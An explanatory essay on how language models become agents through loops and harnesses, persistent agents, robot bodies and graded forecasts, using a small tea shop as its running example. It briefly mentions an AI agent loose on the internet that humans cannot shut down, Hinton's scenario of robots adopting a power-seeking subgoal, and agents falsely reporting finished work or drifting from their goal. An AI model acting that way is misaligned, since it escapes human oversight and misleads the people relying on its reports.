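# From chatbots to persistent AI agents: continuous pursuit of goals, robot bodies and what is still missing

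## Chatbots, agents and persistent agents

A chatbot is a program that sends a person's message to a large language model, shows the model's reply and stops. An agent uses the same kind of model in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. A persistent agent keeps its goal and stored information between sessions, so it can work toward that goal for weeks or months.

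Consumer versions of persistent agents arrived in 2026. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes three: Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark, and Dots, which OpenAI introduced on September 29. Each works on a computer in the cloud and continues after the user leaves. Some people have also suggested a bolder idea, that within about a year developers could get existing language models to reason continuously toward goals that people specify, and put them in robot bodies. Judging that idea requires knowing which parts of such a system already exist. The word "agent" doesn't help much, because people use it for everything from a chatbot with a search button to a machine with its own goals.

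This example compares what each kind of system would do if told to "keep this small shop's stock in order". The shop sells tea. It has 14 tins of Earl Grey left, sells six a week, and waits ten days for a delivery.

### What happens when a chatbot answers

The owner types those numbers into a chatbot and asks what to do. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. (On recent models of Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, a token averages roughly 0.555 words, by the estimate of the third-party site AI Toolbox.) The model takes these numbers as input and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

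p(next token | all the tokens so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the predictions were good. Using the model does not change the weights, so engineers call them frozen. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

*AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026), a study of the carbon emissions of agents, divides this work into two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In *decode*, it produces the reply one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. The computation stops when the model produces a marker for the end of its reply or reaches a length limit set by the developer.

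The chatbot's answer about the tea may be good. Fourteen tins will last a little over 16 days and delivery takes ten, so the owner should order within six days. But nothing happens on day six, because no process is tracking the date or running the model on the tea question. The model is a very large file of numbers on servers that are processing other people's requests.

### Why a chat seems to remember

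Suppose the owner comes back an hour later, types "and the green tea?", and gets an answer that takes the ten-day delivery into account. The chat application creates this appearance of memory by sending the model the entire earlier conversation again, with the new question at the end.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, has a small example of this. A developer sends a greeting, which counts as 12 input tokens. To continue, the developer sends the greeting again with Claude's reply and a new question, for a total of 30 input tokens. By default the interface is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing of the conversation between requests. Anthropic adds that developers can write the earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from the invented history. This is expected from the formula above, whose only inputs are the text and the weights,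 which are the same for every customer.

The text has a maximum length, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced windows of a million tokens, or around 555,000 words at the rate above. A long enough chat will still fill a window of that size. According to Anthropic, a chat application can then drop the oldest messages first ("first in, first out").

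Resending everything is also wasteful. If each of 100 requests adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation, the final transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about five million tokens of input (1,000 for the first request, 2,000 for the second, up to 100,000 for the last). Yan and colleagues ran 60 benchmark tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, and found that input made up 99.1% of all the tokens processed. However, the provider had cached the intermediate results for text it had processed before, so it did not have to recompute 94.6% of the input.

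A cache does not count as memory in the sense that matters for an agent, because it holds the results of processing text that the developer is sending anyway. If the cache is lost, rebuilding it takes time and energy, but no information is lost. The scheduler that Yan and colleagues built depends on this. It can move a running task to a data centre on a cleaner power grid, where the new site rebuilds the cache from the transcript, but it does so only when the expected carbon saving outweighs the extra work of rebuilding.

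Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026) describes a feature that lets the company store the transcript, so developers send only the new messages. By Anthropic's figures, the median wait for the first token fell by about 35% on requests of 500,000 to a million tokens. The feature doesn't give the model any more memory, since Claude still processes the full conversation on every turn. A thread also expires five minutes after its last request. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic prueba hilos de mensajes para acelerar agentes de larga duración*, OpenAI has a similar option and likewise bills for all the earlier tokens.

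### Giving the model something to do

Developers use tools to turn the model's text into actions like ordering the tea. A tool is a function that software can run for the model, such as looking up a stock table, searching the web or submitting an order form. The model outputs text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs, a program runs the tool, and the result goes into the context window for the next call.

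The program that does all this is the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, the management of the context window, and the guardrails. An agent in the strict sense is therefore a model plus a harness, although people tend to credit or blame the model for what the two do together, and their contributions can be hard to separate. For example, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they changed the harness to reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, so the resets were unnecessary. A test of an agent is always a test of a particular model and harness together, and a harness built for an older model may correct problems that a newer one doesn't have.

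The parts of an agent can even run in different buildings. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) covers a version of Anthropic's ready-made harness that companies can run themselves. The customer operates a server, a database that holds the history of each session, and the machines on which the agent's commands run. Claude runs outside the customer's network, receiving prompts and returning completions. The separation is even clearer in OpenClaw, which can call GPT or Gemini models through adapters. A shop owner could switch from one to the other and the agent would still have all its records. Whether it would be "the same agent" is debatable, but its continuity clearly doesn't lie in the model.

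An agent that stops when its task is done can carry out the errand itself. It opens the sales spreadsheet, finds that Earl Grey and two other teas are running low, checks the supplier's prices, places an order, confirms that the order went through, and writes the owner a short report. That might take twenty calls to the model with no human help in between, and it's a real advance on advice. But the owner asked for the stock to be kept in order, and this agent stops after restocking once, so three weeks later the shelf is empty again.

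### Existing continuously, running now and then

Companies that sell persistent agents use a fairly settled vocabulary for them. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a session is the transcript of messages and tool calls, and a run is one stretch of work in which the agent handles an incoming event, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. According to Anthropic, an "always-on" agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while asleep. *Long-running agents*, from Cloudflare, which sells hosting for such systems, calculates that if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any given moment and the other 9,900 exist only as stored data.

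An agent relies heavily on that stored data because each new session starts blank. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift, so the project depends on their handover notes.

In the tea shop, a timer goes off every evening. The harness wakes the model with the owner's standing instruction, the notes from earlier runs and the day's sales. One of the notes records that the supplier was four days late in March. With 14 days to allow for instead of ten, the slack on the Earl Grey is about two days and not six, so the agent places the order tonight, updates its notes, and the computation stops until tomorrow. (The chatbot would have given the same advice, if the owner had remembered March.)

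An agent of this kind is event-driven. A continuously thinking agent is also possible: the harness would call the model again and again through the night, even with no tea sales and no new information. People often confuse the two, partly because marketing departments like the term "always-on" and partly because users can't easily tell them apart from the outside. The prediction about continuous reasoning seems to be about continuously thinking agents, while the architecture that Anthropic describes is event-driven. It's hard to see what a stock-keeping agent would gain from thinking through the night, but the case for continuous thinking is easier to make when the task is an open research problem.

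### Four properties that people run together

When someone calls a system "agentic" or "autonomous", they may mean that it takes many steps, that it keeps state, that it starts work without a prompt, or that it chooses its own goals. These come apart quite easily:

| System | Takes many steps | Keeps state | Starts unprompted | Chooses its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One simple step, endlessly repeated | The set temperature | Yes | No |
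| Script that runs every night | Yes, the same ones each time | If the programmer has it write a file | Yes, by the clock | No |
| Coding agent that stops when its task is done | Yes, chosen along the way | Within the session | No | No |
| Assistant that watches an inbox for months | Yes, chosen along the way | Yes | Yes | No |

Machines that persist and start themselves are old and easy to build. Thermostats were pursuing a specified goal without supervision long before most people owned computers, but they can't deal with situations their designers didn't anticipate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, describes this limit in terms of feedback control, which it says explains how a machine closes the gap between its current state and a target, but not how it settles which of several possible targets matters at the moment. Coding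 agents are flexible but don't persist. Persistent agents are new because they combine flexibility with persistence.

Ámbito's *Claude Duet* describes a real example of the inbox assistant, an Anthropic product in limited preview for paying users in the United States. It goes through a person's mail, calendar and work applications without being asked and flags what needs attention. It asks for permission before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything. It also connects to the online shop software Shopify, which makes the tea example plausible.

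The inbox assistant may still be reactive by Dias Ferreira's definition, which covers any behaviour set off by an outside trigger, including events and schedules as well as user requests. He defines proactive agency as weighing the situation against standing commitments and deciding whether to act, ask, wait or keep quiet. He calls this the activation problem. His example is a personal agent that picks up a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours. An agent that interrupts the user separately for each of these has failed, even if it perceived them all correctly.

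This is a fair point about what makes such assistants useful, but it defines "unprompted" too strictly. Every computer process starts because of some signal. If a timer starts the model each evening with a standing instruction to judge whether anything needs doing, the model still determines whether anything happens. The nightly script also runs on a timer, but it makes no such judgement. The column in the table should therefore probably be read as a minimum, and the table doesn't cover the quality of the judgement.

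The last column has a "no" in every row. The inbox assistant picks subgoals, such as finding a free slot before it proposes a meeting, and the shop's agent might try a second supplier when the first is out of stock. But neither sets its own overall goal, as the shop's agent would if it decided that the shop should sell coffee. Dias Ferreira separates these cases by who holds authority over the agent, rather than by where its goals came from. A coding agent and a standing assistant are both *delegated*, because somebody has authorised them and can revoke the authorisation. An *autonomous* agent, in his sense, answers to no such person. The prediction concerns goals that people specify, so it requires the properties in the first three columns but not the fourth.

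### A first list of what is missing

Companies already sell persistent agents, but the agents still have limitations. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known limitations of generative and agentic AI into five categories, each with three parts. The researchers, at the University of Alabama, read across the literature on memory, planning, self-correction, world models and continual learning and grouped the recurring problems, a method they call narrative synthesis. They ran no experiments and describe no search protocol or rule for which papers to include. The taxonomy shows where researchers have reported problems, but not how often current agents have them, and another team might have grouped the problems differently.

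The five gaps are as follows, with invented examples from the tea shop:

- Persistent state. Memory sits outside the model, models are unreliable at revising their beliefs when new evidence comes in, and they hold no stable hidden commitments between interactions. The agent files a note that deliveries now take 14 days and goes on planning with ten.
- Goal-directed autonomy. Agents don't form goals of their own, their plans are brittle over long periods, and they are prone to goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal they were given. After two months the agent is mostly hunting for discounts.
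- Self-monitoring and control. Models often miss their own errors without outside help, their stated confidence shifts with the wording of a question, and they answer when they ought to decline. A slip turns 14 tins into 140 and the evening report is cheerful.
- Environment interaction. Models lack a steady picture of causes and effects, can't reliably tell when a tool is needed, and treat feedback as more history instead of a reason to change course. The agent sends the same order to a supplier who has already rejected it twice.
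- Learning and adaptation. Training on new material can damage old abilities, and edits to one fact can disturb others. After a year in the shop, the agent knows the place only through its notes.

Some of these are more obviously defects than others. Akinrele and colleagues count external memory against current systems, but it is a problem only if a system fails to retrieve the right information from it. The absence of self-generated goals is no handicap for an owner who already has a goal in mind, and most owners would presumably prefer it. Poor belief revision and goal drift are much more serious, since either could ruin a pursuit that lasts for months. However, the survey's evidence on both may be out of date. It relies on a 2024 benchmark called Belief-R for belief revision and a 2025 technical report for goal drift, and several generations of models have come out since.

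The survey also doesn't provide a way to assess the current state of agents. It sketches some measures, including a consistency score based on one minus the ratio of contradictions to episodes of reasoning. But it calls the formulas illustrative and leaves the exact function open, so they have not yet produced a score for any agent.

The taxonomy also covers only cognitive gaps, but persistent agents have met other kinds of obstacles. Shivam reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent, citing how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials; Meta disputes the security concerns. Meta has also been testing a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse can't complete. The shop's agent could similarly fail to order from a tea supplier who only takes orders by phone, however good the agent's memory was.

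## The prediction and its dated versions

The prediction combines four claims: that developers can get a language model to reason continuously toward a goal, that they can put it in a robot body, that this requires engineering around existing models rather than a new kind of model, and that the work takes about a year. The prediction has no single author. People have published parts of it since at least 2020, some with deadlines.

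Each claim has a weak reading, which is fairly easy to satisfy, and a strong reading, which would matter much more if it came true. People who say the prediction has basically happened and people who say it's nowhere close are often using different readings.

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading | What would show that the strong reading is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous reasoning | The agent returns to its goal for weeks, whenever a timer or event wakes it | The agent thinks without pause, and the extra thinking improves its work | After a month on an open-ended goal, it beats the same model given equal computation in separate short runs |
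| Robot body | A language model's output determines what a robot does | The robot does varied physical work in places its developers have never seen | It works for weeks in an unfamiliar shop or home with no remote operator |
| Engineering only | Newer models of the same kind are allowed | The models available on the date of the prediction are good enough | Someone keeps the old weights, changes only what surrounds them, and the system works |
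| About a year | Somebody demonstrates the system within 12 months | Ordinary customers rely on it within 12 months | Paying customers use it for routine work by the deadline |

The persistent agents that companies began selling in 2026 already satisfy the weak reading of continuous reasoning. Testing the strong reading requires a comparison, because it is easy to keep a model running nonstop. A model that runs continuously for a month might do better than one that starts up every evening simply because it uses far more computation. Comparing the two with equal computation would show whether continuity helps.

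Researchers satisfied the weak reading of the robot claim in 2023. In *ChatGPT for Robotics* (2023), ChatGPT wrote code for tasks that included flying a drone and handling objects, and it solved several of them from instructions in ordinary language. *From Text to Motion* (2023) describes Alter3, a humanoid robot with 43 axes of movement, whose motions GPT-4 generated from verbal descriptions. Alter3 could also gesture during a conversation, but unpacking a delivery of tea would require far more.

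The engineering claim depends on what counts as an existing model. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an essay from early 2026 by a veteran programmer, has evidence for both sides. He describes agents as traditional software that developers can improve piece by piece, while every new release of a model is a big project. But he also had the impression that he couldn't be productive without looking at the code until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If he's right, better harnesses weren't enough, and coding agents needed a better model of the same kind. That fits the weak reading and counts against the strong one, although it's one person's experience with one sort of work. The strong reading also fails if a robot needs a separate network trained on movement data, because somebody has had to train a new model.

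The one-year claim needs a start date, because otherwise people can renew it every year and the deadline never arrives. The whole prediction comes true only if a single system satisfies all four claims. If someone gives each claim an 80% chance of holding, provided the ones before it hold, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A person can therefore think each claim is likely and still expect the whole prediction to fail.

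### The argument for the prediction

The argument has five premises, and each has an obvious objection:

1. The model already plans in text. If the tea shop's owner asks how to restock, it lists sensible steps. *Objection:* a plan can read well and still fail, because the model has misjudged what causes what.
2. A loop supplies continuity. *Objection:* the loop carries mistakes forward along with progress.
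3. Files supply memory. *Objection:* an agent that has saved a note may not find it, or may not act on it.
4. Tools or motors supply action. *Objection:* a moving robot needs new commands faster than a large model can produce them.
5. All of these exist. *Objection:* parts that work separately may not work reliably together.

Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* argues that the step from software to robots is appealing because language models are trained on text about practically everything but can't touch anything, while robots can act in the world but have almost no information about it. A language model could answer nearly any question that comes up when a robot makes a meal from what's in a particular kitchen.

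Even if all five premises are true, they support only the claim that developers can build such a system. They contain nothing about speed, so the one-year deadline needs a separate argument. Developers had a version of every part by the end of 2023, including the robots. Anyone who predicts today that the combination will take a year should be able to say what has changed since then. (A reasonable answer is that the models are much better, but that answer gives up the strong reading of the engineering claim.)

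In *On AutoGPT* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an essay by Sarah Constantin, who doubted that anyone would soon build an AI agent capable of threatening humanity. She thought such an agent would need a causal model of the world and goal robustness, both of which language models lacked. An agent has goal robustness if it still pursues the same goal when its way of describing the world changes. For example, if the tea shop switched from selling tins to selling loose tea by weight, an agent with a robust goal would work out what "in order" now means for the stock. Constantin didn't expect either capability in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s.

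Zvi replied that a working model of the world has to include causes, so causal understanding should arrive as the models improve. He thought that software wrapped around a model could provide as much goal robustness as humans have. But he expected this to take "the whole internet tinkering at this for years", so even he, the more optimistic of the two, wasn't predicting it within a year. Constantin was also talking about a far more capable agent than a shop needs. An agent that only keeps stock could get by with much less causal understanding and goal robustness.

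### Forecasts about agents

Leo Gao (2020) described most of the design in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading language model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. GPT-3 had no memory of past interactions and couldn't pursue a goal, but Gao argued that a model has to learn about the world to predict text very well. Early in training, it improves most by getting spelling and grammar right. Once those are nearly perfect, it can only improve by being logically consistent and by knowing what tends to happen next in the world the text describes.

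He then proposed a way to turn this knowledge into an agent. The developer gives the system a goal, such as getting as many paperclips as possible, and asks the model to list the actions available in its current situation. For each action, the model imagines several ways that events might go and predicts the reward in each. (If I spend $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, how many will I have?) The estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is roughly the average over these imagined futures:

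Q(s, a) ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here Rᵢ is the reward that the model predicts in the *i*th future. The agent picks the action with the highest value, then uses the model to break that action into smaller and smaller subgoals until the steps are simple enough to write as computer code or keystrokes. The agent keeps a summary of its situation as ordinary text, which the model occasionally trims to make room.

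This would take a lot of computation. With five possible actions, 20 imagined futures for each and ten steps in each future, the model would generate a thousand imaginary steps before the agent acted. Today's agents mostly skip the search and try one real action at a time. This takes less computation, and real results can correct the model's wrong predictions, but real actions, such as placing an order, are harder to undo than imagined ones.

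Gao gave no date and didn't mention robots. He called the idea a thought experiment and said GPT-3 wasn't good enough at modelling the world. He hoped bigger models would be better at it, and called this his biggest assumption. His essay therefore supports only the weak reading of the engineering claim.

In the spring of 2023 the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop with outside memory and web access, and people began to attach dates to the idea. Some thought the necessary components already existed. In June 2023 the blogger z0u suggested that people might one day look back and see that AutoGPT had every component of AGI, and that robot bodies weren't necessary. This is the purest form of the argument's fifth premise, and z0u gave it a 1% chance. A reader commenting on *On AutoGPT* was more confident about the engineering and predicted that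 improvements to the loop's code and to its stored memories would make each other more useful.

Zvi guessed that agents of this kind would start to matter economically once they could use something like GPT-4.5, or in "something like a year" if that model took a long time. He expected people to call them overhyped in the meantime. He thought the agents that succeeded would do bounded tasks, with a lot of manual checking, and would often stop to ask for human help. He also predicted that by the end of 2023 somebody would have "meaningfully" set an agent loose on the internet with no way for humans to shut it down.

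The description has held up better than the dates. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that agents were becoming very good at automating specific, discrete tasks, which is close to what he described. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told the magazine that handing coding work to an agent through a chat message had seemed futuristic two years earlier and was now standard practice. By Levie's account, the change came more than a year after AutoGPT, at least for most engineering teams. The forecast about agents loose on the internet is harder to judge because "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

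Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test that would be easier to score. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (June 2023), an AI system would get $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and listing the item for sale. The article reported that Suleyman expected a machine to pass within two years.

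The researcher Jessica Taylor quotes a later, more cautious statement by Suleyman in *2023 in AI predictions*, her collection of dated forecasts. In this version the system has three months to create and sell the product, and Suleyman thinks it "quite likely" that within five years AI will be able to do most of the tasks involved without help. This is a different forecast, because a system could do most of the tasks and still lose all the money.

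The profit requirement also makes the original test noisy. Most human founders couldn't multiply their money by ten either, so failure would be weak evidence that an agent lacks ability, and one success among thousands of attempts might be luck. It would be more informative to count the steps the system completes without help, which the five-year version comes closer to doing.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast with a deadline of about a year. In January 2025 he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce (Peck, 2025, *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you*). He did not mention robot bodies. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was more specific, saying that ChatGPT would go from being very smart to doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking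 hotel rooms.

A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, judged that none of this had happened. He wrote that agents had become impressive at programming, but that nothing equivalent had appeared for other kinds of work. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser, spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Such limitations also make it very unlikely that any agent could have passed Suleyman's test by June 2025. Newport quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who thinks the underlying technology will never deliver what the companies promised. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who was less dismissive but told an interviewer in October 2025 that agents were about a decade away from working properly (Fortune, 2025).

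Newport's verdict seems right for 2025 outside programming. Altman's prediction used "may", so strictly it can't turn out false. Weil's version can be tested, and it did badly. But the result depends a good deal on when the prediction is checked. OpenClaw, the open-source agent system, appeared in November 2025, and one of Newport's readers commented that they had agreed with him until they saw it. By October 2026 several large companies were selling persistent agents to consumers. A forecast that is wrong on December 31 may be off by ten months or by ten years, and those two errors should affect the next forecast quite differently.

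### Forecasts about robots

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the groundwork for modern AI, gave a warning about robots in May 2023, just after resigning from Google. Chloe Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reports that he imagined a bad actor, such as Vladimir Putin, giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals. Such a system might eventually conclude that it needed more power. Hinton called this a worst case and gave no date, so it can't be graded as a prediction, though it is sometimes mistaken for one.

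The ability to create subgoals was already ordinary. Gao's design has the model create them, and so did AutoGPT, which people already had on their computers when Hinton spoke. A subgoal such as "find a second tea supplier" is harmless. Hinton worried about one particular subgoal, getting power, which helps with almost any final goal, so an agent could adopt it even if nobody had asked for it.

*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (October 2023) comes closest to the full prediction. Written by someone who worked at robotics startups, it lists guesses for each year, each with a probability of about 40% to 70%. One guess was that in 2025 agents built on language models would run delivery robots, as well as household and factory robots in demonstrations. The models would work in these robots more or less "out of the box", though not with complete reliability. This covers the robot body and the engineering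 claim, but the deadline was a little over two years away.

The forecaster graded the list after 15 months and again after 27. The robot forecast got "Leans False". Companies had demonstrated household and factory robots that used language models, and Tesla and Figure AI had small deployments in car factories. But as far as the forecaster knew, delivery robots didn't use language models, even for planning a route. Models that could respond to live video weren't reliable enough to control a robot directly. So the forecast was right about demonstrations but wrong about working robots, even with more than twice the time that the one-year prediction allows.

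The software forecasts did better. Of ten forecasts for 2025, the forecaster marked six as true or leaning true, two as debatable and two as false or leaning false. Six out of ten is consistent with guesses made with 40% to 70% confidence. However, the forecaster admitted that three of the six were trivial, such as that language models would improve at language tasks. Without those, the score is three out of seven, or 43%, near the bottom of that range. The forecaster concluded that the list had been about right on software and "too bullish on robotics". The biggest mistake was expecting models to keep learning while in use.

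In the 2023 comments on the forecast, another person who worked in robotics had pointed out the likely obstacle, which was that models of GPT-4's size were too slow and expensive for real-time control. The forecaster suggested that a language model could give general instructions such as "fold the clothes" while smaller, faster programs handled the movements. This keeps the language model in the robot but leaves most of the difficulty of folding a shirt to the other programs.

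Yuchen Lin, a researcher who studied how well language models plan everyday physical tasks, was more cautious. He gave the example of reheating coffee in a microwave, which is hard for a robot even if a language model has given it the location of everything. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where he did his doctorate, he thought a definitive answer to the problem was three to five years away.

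Some agents can already act in the physical world without a robot body. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a startup that lets agents hire people. In February 2026 the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. For many goals, hiring people works as well as using a robot and is available now, so it probably reduces the pressure to put every agent in a body.

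### Which forecasts get graded

Nobody has a complete list of "within a year" forecasts, and the ones people remember aren't a fair sample, so these missed deadlines don't show that such forecasts are nearly always wrong. Newport picked statements by executives who had a commercial reason to be optimistic because their companies were selling agents. The robotics forecaster chose which guesses to publish and then decided how generously to mark them.

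Jessica Taylor's method is more systematic. When she sees a prediction about AI, she sets an email reminder for the date it comes due. But she can only record dated predictions that she happens to see. A reader complained that her list was mostly people who expected dramatic progress soon. Taylor replied that long timelines had seemed like the default view to her, while people around her kept making specific claims about the near future. She added some sceptics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to take centuries to eclipse humans at almost all tasks. She also asked whether the prominent sceptics Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had ever said that AGI would *not* arrive by a particular date, because a quick search had found no such prediction.

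This skews the record against optimists, who collect most of the early failures whichever side turns out to be closer to the truth. A forecast of "within a year" can be shown to be wrong a year later. Nobody can mark "not any time soon" wrong because it names no date, and a forecast of "centuries" can't be proved wrong in the forecaster's lifetime unless AI arrives early. Constantin's forecast about the 2020s has more than three years left, and Suleyman's five-year forecast comes due at the end of 2028.

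## How a loop turns a language model into an agent

A language model outputs text and stops, so an agent needs a program that keeps calling it. The core of that program fits in a few lines:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal
steps = 0
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call: stop and show reply to the user
    result = run the tool call
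    add result to context
    steps = steps + 1
    if steps = limit: stop
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and their inputs, the rules about which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. It then follows the lines above, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

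The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. This is a weak check of whether the task is done, because a model that writes "I added the diagram" ends the loop whether or not the diagram exists. For some work, developers can add a stricter check, such as having a coding agent's harness run the program's tests before it accepts the result. The step limit ends the loop if the model never writes a closing message.

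Codex adds new material only at the end of the prompt, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one and OpenAI can reuse the cached computation. This match is easy to break by accident, as an early version of Codex did by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

### One complete run

Suppose the tea shop's owner asks an agent to reorder Earl Grey if it's running low. In this invented run, the harness calls the model six times:

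| Call | Model's reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current stock is the place to start. | Read the stock table | Earl Grey: 14 tins, six sold a week |
| 2 | That will last about 16 days and delivery takes ten, so an order is due. | Search the supplier's catalogue for "Earl Grey tin" | Error: no such product. Similar: Earl Grey caddy 125 g, Earl Grey caddy 250 g, Lady Grey caddy 125 g |
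| 3 | The supplier calls tins "caddies" and has two sizes. The last invoice will show which one the shop sells. | Open the last invoice | 24 Earl Grey caddies, 125 g |
| 4 | The same order will do. | Order 24 Earl Grey caddies, 125 g | Accepted, order 4471 |
| 5 | The order needs checking. | Look up order 4471 | 24 Earl Grey caddies, 125 g, due in ten days |
| 6 | The stock is on its way. | None | The loop stops and the owner gets a short report |

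When the search in the second call fails, the harness adds the error message to the context like any other result, and the model takes it into account in its next output. Recovery depends on how informative the message is and how well the model uses it. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent's Wikipedia tool also returns useful information when a search fails, listing five similar titles if the article doesn't exist. If the supplier's catalogue had returned only the word "error", the model might well have sent the same search again.

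Tools also return error messages only for mistakes they can detect. If the model had skipped the invoice and guessed the 250 g caddy, the supplier would have accepted the order, and the check in the fifth call would have confirmed 24 caddies of the wrong size.

### Reasoning in one reply and reasoning across steps

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, within one reply. In the second call, the model uses one to work out, from numbers already in the context, that 14 tins will last about 16 days. But no chain of thought, however long, could have revealed that this supplier calls its tins caddies. The agent had to try a search, see the result and change its plan, which is reasoning across steps.

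Yao and colleagues put this in symbols. At step *t* the agent has a context of alternating observations *o* and actions *a*:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The model chooses the next action given that context. Normally the action comes from a set *A* of things the agent can do in its environment, such as searching or ordering. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is every possible piece of text. An action from *L* is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and produces no observation, so its only effect is to make the context longer:

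cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

A thought is worth having if the longer context leads to better actions later on.

"Reasoning continuously" means reasoning across several replies, since each reply has a maximum length. Even making the agent think without pause, the stronger sense of the phrase, takes very little programming. A developer changes the stopping test so that a reply with no tool call leads to another call of the model, and the agent can then keep thinking without new observations. The harness also has to carry the reasoning from one call to the next, or the agent will start from scratch each time.

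### ReAct, the pattern from 2022

Yao and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, tested ReAct, a loop that combines thoughts and actions, on Google's language model PaLM-540B. They kept the model's weights frozen and taught it the format with a few worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right with ReAct. That was slightly more than the 25.7% it got when it acted without writing thoughts, but slightly less than the 29.4% it got when it wrote a chain of thought and answered from memory.

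The researchers then read 50 failed attempts by each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of chain of thought and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23%. Because the two methods failed in different ways, combining them worked best. The researchers ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, took the most common answer from 21 chains of thought. This raised the score to 35.1%.

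ReAct helped more on longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores that can take more than 50 steps, it succeeded 71% of the time with its best prompt, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On a simulated shopping site, it bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans.

*ReAct* attributes its agents' performance to interleaving thoughts with actions, but this explanation has less support than the loop itself. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT models did better in ALFWorld when the examples in the prompt didn't interleave the two. Replacing the thoughts with weak or irrelevant guidance did no harm either, and sometimes helped. The agents were still acting and seeing results, so these experiments cast doubt on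 the value of those particular thoughts but not on the loop.

### AutoGPT, the experiment from 2023

ReAct's agents were given a question to answer or a game to finish, while AutoGPT's users could type in any goal. According to the project's own page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the program "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to achieve that goal. GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks, ranked them, carried out the top one and added new tasks to the queue. In *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) call AutoGPT the first agent platform based on a large language model, and say its central idea is to split a task into smaller ones until the program can execute them directly.

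*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), an article on Jina AI's blog, reproduces one step by an agent that was supposed to build a to-do list website. The model wrote its thoughts, its reasoning, a three-part plan and a criticism of the plan ("None"), then asked to search Google for the latest version of a web framework. The user typed "y" to approve the command, or approved a batch of commands in advance. The model's output became part of its next prompt, so the agent was largely prompting itself.

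An investor called Nakajima created BabyAGI, a similar program, in the same weeks. Fortune (2023) reports that he set out to build a company run entirely by GPT-4, and realised only later that his program was better suited to doing tasks than to founding startups.

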